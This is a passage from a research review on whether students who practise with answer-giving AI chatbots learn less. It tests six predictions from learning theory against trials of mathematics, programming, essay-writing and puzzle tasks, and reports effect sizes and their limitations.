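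4. Easy practice compares worse as the delay before the test grows. This follows from the Bjorks' theory of memory, and Kaminske points to the same pattern in studies of spacing and retrieval practice. Researchers can test this by assigning learners at random to an early or a late test, and the prediction fails if the gap between easy and hard practice is no wider on the late one. The early test should come within minutes, because the gap in Roediger and Karpicke's first experiment did not widen between two days and a week. Learners also shouldn't revise in between, as the Nigerian pupils did, and the late test shouldn't be so hard that everyone scores near zero.

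5. Novices facing complex material lose least from full explanations, and may gain. This is cognitive load theory's contribution, and the comparison is with solving the same problems unaided. Researchers should measure what learners know, and count the elements they must hold in mind, before practice begins. The prediction fails if full explanations of complex material serve advanced learners as well as they serve novices. Earlier evidence makes this the least secure of the six. McLaren, van Gog and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the assistance dilemma*, compared four kinds of teaching material and found that worked examples took the least time and effort. But none of the four particularly suited learners with either low or high prior knowledge. The finding that students learned more by failing than by asking for help on unfamiliar steps is also awkward for this prediction.

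6. Learners rate the easier condition as the better one for learning. This comes from research on desirable difficulties, in which learners such as Roediger and Karpicke's rereaders misjudged their own learning. Researchers should ask learners how much they expect to remember, not whether they enjoyed the session, and should ask before the test. The prediction fails if learners rate the harder condition as highly as the easier one. Someone who has heard warnings about AI may mark it down for that reason alone, so it would help to ask for a predicted test score as well.

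Predictions 3 and 5 are compatible because prediction 3 is about when people should get an explanation, while prediction 5 compares getting one with getting none. But the underlying theories conflict over novices who attempt a complex problem before it has been explained to them. Cognitive load theory implies that the attempt teaches them little, while Kapur expects it to prepare them for the explanation. Giving novices the same explanation either before or after an attempt would test the two theories against each other.

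### One student and one equation

Suppose a student named Maya has to solve *y* = (*x* + *b*)/*c* + *a* for *x*. The equation is similar to those in Sale and Muldner's program. Maya can solve 2*x* + 5 = 3 but gets lost when every quantity is a letter. Subtracting *a* from both sides, multiplying by *c* and then subtracting *b* gives *x* = *c*(*y* − *a*) − *b*.

Maya could use an answer-giving assistant (a general chatbot that supplies a full solution when asked) in three ways. She could ask for only the answer and copy it. She could ask for each step and the reason for it, then read the explanation carefully. Or she could try the problem for ten minutes before asking for the same explanation.

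If she tries first, she might multiply by *c* too early, forget to multiply *a* as well, and end up with *x* = *cy* − *b* − *a*. She can test this with *x* = 4, *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 3. The original equation gives *y* = 3, but putting that into her formula gives *x* = 6 instead of 4. She now knows her formula is wrong and has a reason to look closely at what happens to *a* in the explanation.

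A month later, her teacher sets a test without AI. It includes an equation of the same form in different letters and one of a new kind, with *x* in the denominator. Copying would have earned Maya full marks on the homework, but it should leave her with the lowest score on this test (prediction 1). Reading the explanation should prevent most of that loss (prediction 2), particularly because equations in letters are new to her and she has many parts to keep track of (prediction 5). Trying first should make little difference on the familiar equation but help her with the new one (prediction 3).

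If the test had come five minutes after the homework, copying would have looked less harmful, because Maya would still have remembered the formula (prediction 4). If asked that evening how much she had learned, she would probably have rated her learning higher after either of the quick methods than after ten minutes of getting it wrong (prediction 6).

The theories predict, however, that a classmate who solved a dozen such equations last week would learn little from the explanation and would do better to solve the equation alone and then check the result.

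How much Maya loses by copying also depends on what she would have done without the chatbot. She misses out on practice if she would have worked through the problem with her notes and corrected her mistakes, but she loses much less if she would have stared at the page and handed in nothing.

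## Do people who get answers from AI do worse without it?

In most controlled experiments, people who practise with an answer-giving AI assistant score lower on an unaided test than people who practise without it, at least when the test comes straight after practice. These experiments directly test prediction 1, that supplied answers raise scores during practice and lower them afterwards. They provide weaker evidence on prediction 2, that the loss falls on people who take answers and not on those who ask for explanations. They provide the least evidence on prediction 4, that easy practice compares worse as the delay before the test grows, because many researchers tested people within minutes and so did not measure retention.

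### A trial in Turkish classrooms

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these trials, run at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, covering about 15 per cent of the term's curriculum. In each session, the teacher first went over a topic the class had already studied and solved an example or two on the board. Pupils then worked through practice problems and took an exam with books and laptops closed, in which every question closely resembled one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades, which gave pupils a reason to try in the exam, but also to get practice answers from wherever they could.

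The school places pupils in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT and usually gave the solution when asked. The rest had GPT Tutor, which was built on the same model but withheld answers. Teachers gave GPT Tutor the correct solution and a list of common mistakes for each problem.

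The table gives average scores out of 100. The score for each of the two AI groups is the average for pupils without AI plus an estimate of the AI's effect that accounts for pupils' earlier grades.

| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. Both are percentages of low averages, so the exam loss was 5.4 marks out of 100, or about 0.19 SD (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.04 to 0.35). GPT Tutor's hints avoided this loss. The tool raised practice scores by 127 per cent, or 36 marks, but exam scores were almost exactly the same as those of students who practised with a textbook and no AI.

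These results support prediction 1, even though the conditions should have made it harder to confirm. According to the theories, practice helps most when learners can solve a reasonable share of the problems and receive corrections. The pupils without AI earned only 28 per cent of the practice marks and had only their books and notes to check their work against, but they still did better in the exam than pupils who had practised with GPT Base.

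GPT Base's mistakes do not seem to explain why pupils who practised with it lost marks in the exam. Bastani and colleagues gave it each of the 57 practice problems ten times, using the pupils' most common message, a plain request for the answer, and it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Where its reasoning tended to be wrong, pupils scored lower on that practice problem but not noticeably lower on the matching exam question. Its arithmetic slips lowered practice marks about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although high school pupils should find slips easier to spot. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were mostly copying, which fits the chat records, where pupils with GPT Base usually just asked for the answer.

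This doesn't fully rule out GPT Base's errors as a cause of the loss. For problems that GPT Base always got right, the estimated exam loss shrinks to 3.5 marks and is no longer clearly different from zero. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers and also had the correct ones, so some of its advantage could have come from accuracy.

Pupils misjudged both tools in the way described in prediction 6. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse than the others, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better in the exam. AI also narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker pupils during practice, but the gap returned in the exam.

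### Learning less or trying less?

A pupil who copies an answer misses some practice. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) propose that people who get used to instant answers also give up sooner when they have to work alone. They tested this in three online experiments with American adults, each about 15 minutes long.

In the first, 354 people worked on fractions, starting with problems such as 5/6 − 1/3 and moving on to ones with two or three steps. About half of them had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a panel beside the first twelve problems. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get a correct reply. This rules out bad advice as an explanation for the results. The panel then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems without AI,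 one of which repeated an earlier problem exactly. Participants in both groups saw the solution to any problem they got wrong. They could skip problems, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

The second experiment used fractions again, and the third used reading questions in the style of the SAT, the American college entrance test. The table shows results on the last three problems, which participants attempted unaided.

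| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, others | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, others | Gap in solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | 0.45 SD |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | 0.20 SD |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | 0.42 SD |

The large gap in the first row is unreliable because the researchers removed weak participants mainly from the group without AI. They dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to exclude anyone who couldn't do basic fractions, but people in the AI group could pass that filter by asking GPT-5. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the worst case, where none of the people removed could have solved any of the final problems, the gap would disappear,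 with averages for everyone of about 55 per cent with AI and 54 per cent without.

Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in the second version, which recruited 667 people. Everyone first solved three easy problems unaided, and the researchers dropped only those who got all three wrong or failed the attention check. This removed 12 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the others. People without AI also had a side panel showing solutions they had already seen, so both groups lost something from the screen before the final problems. The gap in solving fell to 0.20 SD, less than half its earlier size, though chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large (p = 0.019). The gap was similar among people who had got all three easy problems right (78 against 85 per cent). The difference in skipping was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.20 SD estimate is the better of the two, and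 it is close to the loss in the Turkish classrooms.

The reading experiment filtered participants with a single question, which removed slightly more of the AI group than of the others. The gap remained when the researchers also excluded the two lowest scorers in the AI group. A smaller flaw is that only the people without AI saw a panel of reading tips, such as eliminating wrong options.

The AI group's lower scores may partly reflect less effort rather than lost learning. Skipped problems counted as wrong, and in each experiment the extra skipping in the AI group was about half as large as its shortfall in solving. Skipping could therefore account for up to half of the gap, if people would have solved the problems they skipped. Reduced effort could explain more than that, since people can also try half-heartedly and get the answer wrong. The reading result particularly suggests reduced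 effort, because practice on five short passages about subjects such as esports and asteroids can't have taught anyone much about a later passage on bus lanes.

Neither desirable difficulties nor productive failure predicts this, because both concern what learners take away from practice. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change how long people expect a problem to take, and that people who always have help never find out what they can manage alone. If so, a low score just after the AI is removed may partly reflect annoyance or a change of pace, which could pass within the hour. The drop may also be smaller when the result matters. The online participants had nothing to gain from trying, unlike the Turkish pupils, whose exam counted towards their grades.

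### Answers, hints and explanations

After the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the AI. The scores before practice in this table are calculated by subtracting the average changes the researchers report from the later scores.

| Use of the AI | People | Solved before practice | Solved after practice | Skipped after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
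| Mainly for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

This looks like strong support for prediction 2. The groups started with similar scores, but people who took answers got worse, while people who asked for hints ended up doing as well as those who had no AI.

However, people chose how to use the AI. The third row of the table shows that people who ignored it solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems than people who never had it, even though their practice was much the same. The AI can't have caused this advantage, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with, in ways that three easy problems didn't reveal. People who took answers could likewise have been less able or less determined. Someone who wants to finish quickly and collect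 the payment will ask for answers and also skip hard problems later. Liu and colleagues accept that this comparison doesn't establish cause.

A study of programmers has the same limitation. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 regular Python users learn Trio, a library for writing Python programs that handle several jobs at once. None of them had used Trio before. According to the website AI Productivity, one group could chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the other had web search and written documentation. Everyone had 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a 14-question quiz.

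The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, but with 26 people in each group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group finished only a little faster, with a median time of about 19.5 minutes against 23, and that difference could easily be chance.

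The Decoder, a news site, points out that people without AI ran into more errors specific to Trio. They had to work out what had gone wrong, which is a likely reason for their lead on questions about faults. Working through these errors also resembles the useful kind of failure in Kapur's lessons, where learners could see that an attempt hadn't worked and find out why.

InfoQ (2026), a site for software developers, reports that people in the AI group who asked the model about concepts scored 65 per cent or more on the quiz, while those who left the coding to it scored below 40 per cent. This again agrees with prediction 2, but the comparison divides 26 people into even smaller groups by how they chose to use the AI, and a programmer who is curious about how Trio works will probably learn more with or without AI.

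Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the kind of help pupils got, and the pupils whose model withheld answers did no worse without it. But that model, GPT Tutor, gave hints and asked pupils to show their work rather than explaining a full solution. Prediction 2 is that a learner can receive the whole solution, with reasons, and lose little. None of these researchers assigned some people to bare answers and others to full explanations, so that prediction remains untested here.

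### Tests after days or weeks

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited much longer before testing. In the study, 120 business students at a Brazilian university had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. Barcaui randomly assigned half of them to use ChatGPT (then running GPT-4) and asked the rest to use only notes, books, articles and ordinary web searches. After 45 days, 85 of the students took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5 per cent and the others 68.5 per cent, a difference of 0.68 SD (confidence interval 0.24 to 1.12).

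This is a test of retention, and the result is in the direction that prediction 1 implies. It is less clear what the students had failed to retain, because each prepared one topic but the test drew evenly on all of them. Many questions presumably covered material that a student had met only in classmates' talks, if at all. Barcaui recorded students' prior experience with AI but didn't test what they already knew about the topics. Nobody checked whether the comparison group had avoided ChatGPT, although any secret use would probably have made the gap smaller.

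The students with ChatGPT also spent much less time on the work, an average of 3.2 hours compared with 5.8 for those without it. Barcaui reports that a gap of 0.65 points out of 10 remained after adjusting for study time, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 1.11. However, the standard errors reported with it (0.23 and 0.24) imply a wider interval, from about zero to 1.3, so the students may have remembered less because they studied less. The theories predict that people remember less from an hour of easy study than from an hour of harder study, so testing them requires separating the effect of difficulty from that of study time. This distinction hardly matters to someone deciding whether to study with ChatGPT, since the tool leads people to work faster.

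*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2026) tested 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England three days after they had studied. Members of the team explain in Schools Week that each pupil studied two short history passages. They read one with help from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and took notes on the other, with or without the model's help. Pupils understood and remembered more of a passage when they had taken notes, whether or not they also used the model.

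The trial had no group that only read the passages, so it can't show whether using the model did harm. The model may have helped pupils a little, but less than taking notes did. Kreijkes and colleagues left out a reading-only group partly because they had too few pupils for another comparison, and partly because they assumed that doing anything beyond plain reading would probably improve learning. That assumption may not hold for a pupil who has a model simplify the passage and then reads that version.

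This trial is still useful because the pupils were using the model to understand a text, not to get answers to exercises. Many said that it made difficult material more accessible and less demanding, but they remembered less than when they took notes. The result doesn't contradict prediction 2, which compares explanations with bare answers, but it suggests that even with a good explanation, pupils need to do some of the work themselves. Most pupils still preferred the model to note-taking and thought it had helped them more, as prediction 6 would expect.

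Not every delayed test has found a loss, and in some experiments people retained more after using AI. In *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning*, 50 undergraduates practised writing essays in December 2023, some with a language model and some without. When they wrote an essay unaided 14 days later, the AI group averaged 6.50 and the others 6.23. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.6, so the trial is too small to rule out a loss of about 18 per cent of the average without AI, roughly the same proportion as in the Turkish exam. Undergraduates who have written essays for years may also lose little by skipping one practice session.

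### Less learned or faster forgotten?

People who score low weeks later may have learned less, or they may have learned just as much and forgotten it faster. Researchers can only tell these apart by testing soon after practice and again later. Barcaui expected faster forgetting in the ChatGPT group and drew a steeper forgetting curve for it. But both curves start from an assumed score of 100 per cent on the day of learning, so the difference in steepness reflects only the difference in scores on day 45.

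Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested students twice. They analysed results from 55 first-year computing students in Sydney who had up to 30 minutes to write three short programs in C. One group could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4.5, and the other could use Google with its AI features switched off. The students then answered ten open questions without seeing their code, some about programming in general and others about the details of their own programs. They answered the same questions online 48 hours later.

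| | With ChatGPT | Without AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks for the programs | 89% | 69% | 20 points for ChatGPT |
| Recall at once | 41% | 53% | 12 points against |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% | 13 points against |

Nearly all of the ChatGPT group's disadvantage was there when the students stopped work. The group was 12 points behind the others then and 13 points behind two days later, because it lost 2 points over the two days and the others lost 1. That difference in forgetting could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

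Roediger and Karpicke's first experiment shows the opposite pattern. Rereading led to slightly better recall after five minutes but much worse recall after two days, so its whole disadvantage came from faster forgetting.

The contrast probably arises because rereaders take in the passage, while a student who pastes a task into ChatGPT and submits the reply may never take in the code. Of the 29 students with ChatGPT, 15 worked this way, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or repair it. Seven of the 29 couldn't recall any part of a single line they had just submitted, compared with one of the 26 students without AI. Three finished the hardest task in under a minute. In the Bjorks' terms, these students had gained little retrieval strength or storage strength.

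They had also spent less time on the work, an average of 16.4 minutes against 24.1. Bergh and Vassar, unlike Barcaui, chose not to adjust for this, because ChatGPT was itself the reason the students finished early. They acknowledge that they can't tell from the data whether the other group remembered more because they had thought harder or because they had looked at the material for longer. The questions may also have exaggerated the gap in learning, since students who write a program themselves will remember its details better even if they learn no more about C.

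In most of the other experiments, researchers tested people only once, so the results can't help settle the question. The figures below show how far the AI group fell behind.

| | Immediate unaided test | Delayed test |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | 0.19 SD | None |
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | 0.20 SD | None |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 0.42 SD | None |
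| Shen and Tamkin | 0.74 SD | None |
| Bergh and Vassar | 0.71 SD | 0.77 SD after 48 hours |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | None | Behind note-taking after 3 days |
| Barcaui | None | 0.68 SD after 45 days |

The delayed studies differ from the immediate ones in their learners, tasks and tests, so comparing the two columns doesn't establish that the loss grows with time. The two smallest losses also come from the two largest experiments. Small experiments are more likely to be published when their effects happen to be large, so the figures of around 0.7 SD may be too high.

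The immediate losses are a slight problem for the Bjorks' theory. People who reread fell behind only after a delay, but people who took answers from AI were behind within minutes. That result confirms the prediction, but it gives the theory little extra support because it would also follow from the ordinary idea that people learn little from work they haven't done.

A clearer test would be whether the gap widens with time, as it should under prediction 4. It didn't in Bergh and Vassar's experiment, but their design was likely to hide any widening. Every student answered the questions immediately, which gave them a round of retrieval practice, and such practice greatly reduced forgetting in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment. The students also knew that a follow-up was coming. Both groups forgot almost nothing in two days, so there was little room for one to forget faster than the other.

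Bergh and Vassar also describe an earlier study of beginners learning Python, in which AI improved the code learners wrote but made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately or a week later. So neither of these programming studies found a gap in retention that developed over time.

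## Why do some learners retain more after using AI, and is effort the explanation?

In some experiments, people who used an ordinary chatbot knew more a day or a week later than the comparison groups did. Effort can't be the whole explanation, because some of the people who gained had worked less hard. Effort better explains why AI use sometimes reduces retention, but only if it means practising what will be tested. How hard people feel they are working is a poor guide to how much they learn.

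### A gain that lasted a week

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the clearest gain. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Everyone had a short introductory text and could search the web. Students randomly assigned to the AI group could also use any AI tool, and ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) was already open on their computers. About two-thirds of them used it.

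All the students then answered five multiple-choice questions without AI or notes. About a week later they answered ten new questions and wrote a second essay on the same topic, again unaided. They hadn't known more tests were coming, and only 5 per cent had looked anything up in between.

| | Without AI | Gain with AI | Gain in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test straight after studying | 56.3% | 6.7 points | 0.27 |
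| Test a week later | 49.5% | 5.1 points | 0.27 |
| First essay, AI available | 6.2 out of 10 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Second essay, a week later, unaided | 5.1 out of 10 | 0.3 | 0.20 |

The gain on the tests shrank slightly in percentage points but not in standard deviations (SD), because scores on the second test were less spread out. Both confidence intervals run from just above zero to about 0.5 SD. These figures include students who had access to AI but ignored it, and the estimated gain for those who used it is about 0.4 SD. The differences in overall essay quality could be due to chance. Graders also scored five aspects of each essay, and a week later the AI group was clearly ahead on two of them, style and relevance to the question.

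Prediction 1 is about learners who take answers to problems they would otherwise have practised. Students here most often asked ChatGPT to explain something, so this result doesn't refute it. But the trial does show that unrestricted access to an answer-giving assistant needn't harm retention. If studying with AI were simply an easier version of the same practice, then under prediction 4 the AI group should have fallen behind over time, and there was no sign of that. As in Bergh and Vassar's experiment, though, everyone had taken a test straight after studying, which may have slowed forgetting in both groups.

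One weakness of the study is that about 17 per cent of the AI group cheated on the first test, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could account for up to a third of the immediate gain. Cheating is less likely to explain the gain a week later, when the questions were new.

All the students knew little about their topics at the start, so the result is compatible with prediction 5, that novices lose least from full explanations and may gain. But students in the bottom quarter by college grades or admissions test scores gained only about 0.05 SD. Novices may gain little if they also have trouble asking useful questions or following the replies.

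### Reading more and drafting less

Students without AI spent an average of 32.6 minutes on the task, and access to AI changed this by only a few seconds. The AI group spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, and they enjoyed the work more.

Contractor and Reyes offer this shift as one reason for the gain, but the shift was small. By the students' own estimates, it added about a minute and a half of reading and searching to 15 minutes. Students without AI improved by 1.02 SD over the whole session. Even if all of that improvement came from reading and searching, a tenth more time should add only about 0.1 SD. Much of the gain probably came from students using their reading time better, for example by asking about a confusing sentence and getting a reply that addressed it.

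Contractor and Reyes's trial also gave students little reason to hurry. Anyone who finished early had to stay until 50 minutes had passed, and correct answers earned tickets in a cash lottery. By contrast, Barcaui's students prepared their talks in their own time, and those with ChatGPT spent a little over half as long as those without it. Contractor and Reyes accept that their trial measures learning for a given amount of study time, so it can't show what happens when students use AI to finish sooner.

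They also compared students who had ChatGPT explain things with students who had it write for them, using a language model to sort the conversations. About half of the ChatGPT users sought only explanations or feedback, and about a third only had it produce text. Both columns below include the 8 per cent who did both. The figures are differences from students without AI, in standard deviations.

| | Had AI explain | Had AI write |
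|---|---|---|
| Test straight after studying | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Test a week later | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| First essay, AI available | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Second essay, a week later, unaided | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The essay results match prediction 2. Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in much better first essays, but their unaided essays a week later were no better than those of students who never had AI. Students who asked for explanations showed the opposite pattern.

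The test scores are less clear. Both groups were ahead of the students without AI at first, and both lost about 0.15 SD of their lead over the week. With so few students in each group, the gaps between the groups on the later test (0.29 versus 0.19) and the later essay (0.22 versus 0.02) could be due to chance. The students also chose how to use ChatGPT, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic. Under prediction 2, students who took finished work should have done worse than those without AI, but they did at least as well.

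### Earlier experiments

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 26 estimates from randomised experiments in which students took an unaided test. Of these, 22 came from 13 earlier experiments and the rest from their own. On average, AI raised scores by 0.18 SD.

This average is hard to interpret because it combines very different kinds of help, including teacher-led lessons and tutors that withhold answers. Results vary widely even among ordinary chatbots, from the loss of 0.19 SD in the Turkish classrooms to a gain of 0.67 SD for dental students who used ChatGPT alongside training videos. The average also excludes studies of working professionals and people recruited online, so it misses the losses found by Shen and Tamkin and by Liu and colleagues. Barcaui's trial is also missing, though it appears to meet the inclusion criteria.

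One of the pooled experiments gives better evidence that the way people use AI matters, because it randomly assigned students to different ways of using it. Hou and colleagues had 95 undergraduates revise construction engineering with an AI assistant, with the assistant and a structured method for questioning it, or with lecture slides alone. Compared with the slides, the assistant made little difference on its own (0.09 SD) but a large difference when students also had the method (0.86 SD). The second figure is a rough estimate because each group had only about 30 students.

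Most of the pooled experiments tested students only once. According to Contractor and Reyes, two other studies measured retention and both found gains. But Barcaui found a loss after 45 days, and Bergh and Vassar found one after 48 hours, so the evidence on retention is mixed.

In the older of the two studies, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions, and gave some of them Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The Codex group did far better during training (by 1.67 SD) but scored about the same as the others on an unaided test straight afterwards (61 against 63 per cent). A week later, the Codex group was 0.41 SD ahead at modifying code, though with so few learners the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.9 SD.

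In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) had people practise writing cover letters for job applications. A day later, those who had practised with an AI tool wrote letters unaided that were about 0.41 standard deviations better than those of people who had practised without it. According to the first version of the paper, *Learning not cheating* (2025), the AI group also spent less time on the task, typed less and reported less effort.

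The cover letter results show that people can put in less effort during practice and still do better later, which is evidence against the idea that AI harms learning simply by making work easier. The tools in both studies were much weaker than those of late 2026, so today's models might have larger or smaller effects.

### Are these gains from worked examples?

Finished work from a chatbot resembles a worked example, so cognitive load theory could explain why AI sometimes helps novices. But almost any AI output could count as an example, so the explanation means little unless somebody tests it.

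In a further experiment by Lira and colleagues, some people only read a cover letter that AI had written, with no chance to practise, and later wrote as well as those who had practised with the tool. If using the tool had taught people anything beyond what the example taught, those who practised with it should have done better. The quality of the example seems to have mattered too, because people who practised with AI improved more than those who searched the web for examples and tips.

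This supports the worked-example explanation for cover letters, at least over a day. Cover letters may be unusually well suited to learning from examples, since their form is fairly fixed and a writer can reuse the structure of one letter in the next. An example solution to one algebra problem is less useful to a student who doesn't understand why each step was allowed.

The worked-example explanation fits the Middlebury students badly. Students who had ChatGPT write for them got a finished essay as an example, so they should have written the best essays a week later. Their later essays showed no improvement over those of students without AI, though the estimate is imprecise. More plausibly, AI helped students understand the reading by explaining it, which doesn't require a worked example.

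The worked-example effect is an after-the-fact explanation for the Python beginners' results. Codex gave them finished code to study, but if studying it had taught them more than writing their own, they should have been ahead on the first unaided test as well. A proper check would compare how much beginners and more advanced learners gain from the same finished work. If the theory is right, beginners should gain more, but none of these three studies made that comparison.

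### Less time, less practice, less thought or less persistence

When learners do retain less after using AI, "they made less effort" could mean at least four things. They may have spent less time on the work, practised the tested skill less, thought less hard in each minute, or become quicker to give up. The remedy depends on which of these happened. Longer study sessions could fix the first problem, but they would do little for a student who spends the extra minutes copying.

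People with ChatGPT finished much sooner in Barcaui's trial and in Bergh and Vassar's, so less time probably explains part of the loss in those two studies. It doesn't explain the loss in the Turkish classrooms, where every pupil had sessions of the same length. Spending less time also doesn't always reduce learning, as the cover-letter study shows.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating practice. In the study, 124 American adults solved puzzles in which five clues determined the order of six objects. Everyone worked alone, then practised for 20 minutes, then worked alone again. During practice, some people could press a button to see the correct position of one randomly chosen object. A simple program served as the AI. It was always right but never explained anything.

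People earned one point for each puzzle they solved and were paid according to their points. The researchers deducted 0.1 points per request for help in one group and 0.18 in another, so they could influence how often people asked without telling them how to work. The gain in the table is the rise in correctly placed objects per minute between the first and last rounds.

| Help during practice | Requests per person | Gain in correct objects per minute | Time per puzzle in last round |
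|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

The gains are in the order we would expect if help replaced useful practice. The difference between cheap help and no help is weak evidence, since chance would produce a difference at least this large in the expected direction about one time in ten. Participants were also slower after cheap help than after no help, and this difference is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.01). The three groups were equally accurate in the last round.

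Wu and colleagues found that the number of requests for help didn't predict improvement once they allowed for initial ability, but the share of time people spent on a puzzle before asking did. In their model, one more minute of independent work during the 20 minutes of practice was associated with answers that were 1.5 per cent more accurate and 2.5 per cent faster.

That result is suggestive but tentative. The confidence interval for the link only just excludes zero, and a model using independent time predicted new people's scores only slightly better than one using the number of requests. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did, so they counted as working independently all the time, as did everyone in the group without help. People also chose when to ask, so those who held off may have been more interested in the puzzles and might have improved just as much if they had asked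 sooner.

Mental effort is harder to measure than practice because nobody can see it. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, looked for signs of it in what people typed. Their participants played the ends of board games against a computer, first with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and then alone. The model had the best next move, and its instructions allowed it to give that move to anyone who asked.

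The first study had 139 people play Connect Four. Those who played well alone had more often explained their thinking to the model. A second study had 111 people play Othello, in which the player with the most discs at the end wins. Those who thought aloud more did better alone (a correlation of 0.36), while those who asked for the move more often did worse (−0.22). When help was available, however, people who asked for the move more often tended to finish with more discs (0.38).

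One player's messages were "Where?!" followed by "now?" four times. The conversation lasted 68 seconds, and the player narrowly won with 33 discs but averaged only 24 when playing alone. Another player, who averaged 36 discs alone, explained to the model why a move looked safe. The model pointed out that the opponent could capture along a diagonal, and the player hadn't realised that diagonals counted. A player who only asks for moves may never discover a mistake like that.

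Thinking aloud may help partly because it changes the model's reply. Li and colleagues checked this by rewording real messages and resending them with the rest of the conversation unchanged. The model gave the move more often when they turned a message into a direct request, and described the board more often when they turned it into a question about the previous move. This shows that wording affects the help people get, but not that people who change their wording will play better later. Players who think aloud may simply pay more attention to the game. Skill measured before the help began didn't explain the link between thinking aloud and later play, but those measures barely predicted how well anyone played alone.

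A further 100 people played all the Othello games without AI. On average, people who had used the model finished their unaided games with 0.25 more discs than this group, which is not a reliable difference. Those who thought aloud in at least 40 per cent of their messages finished with 1.78 more discs than the group without AI, and even people who rarely thought aloud did not clearly do worse than that group. However, one game is little practice, and the players without AI were losing heavily in it, so they may not have learned much from it.

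Learners who do better with AI do not always report working harder. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) randomly assigned 85 people, most of them students, to a standard chatbot or one of three versions meant to make them think. One asked users to explain its answers back in their own words, one offered counterarguments, and one gave hints. Users studied an academic concept and then solved a puzzle about weighing coins, or did the two in the reverse order. On the puzzle, people who got hints showed much better understanding than those with the standard chatbot (by 1.14 SD). They did not report working harder, but they sent the model many more messages.

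Feeling that a task is hard is therefore different from doing the kind of thinking that helps, as the Bjorks' account of desirable difficulties implies. But the experiment doesn't isolate mental effort, because the standard chatbot gave long answers, while the other versions gave short ones and had buttons for summaries and quizzes. People also answered the test questions right after each task, so their scores don't measure retention.

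Liu and colleagues suggest a last possibility, that people who have had AI give up sooner when they lose it. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people who had been given cheap help later spent longer on each puzzle and were just as accurate, which doesn't look like giving up. But they were paid for correct answers, unlike the participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Reduced persistence also seems a poor explanation for losses weeks later, unless people keep using AI in the meantime and keep the habit of giving up early.

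Less practice of the tested skill fits more of these results than any other explanation. The Turkish pupils spent the usual time in class but let GPT Base do the kind of mathematics that would be in the exam. The Middlebury students let ChatGPT do some of their drafting, but they were tested on their reading, and they read slightly more. The cover letter study is the main exception, because people who did not practise did as well as those who had practised with AI. Practice may matter less when studying a good example can teach a learner most of what the test requires.

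### Do learners know how much they have learned?

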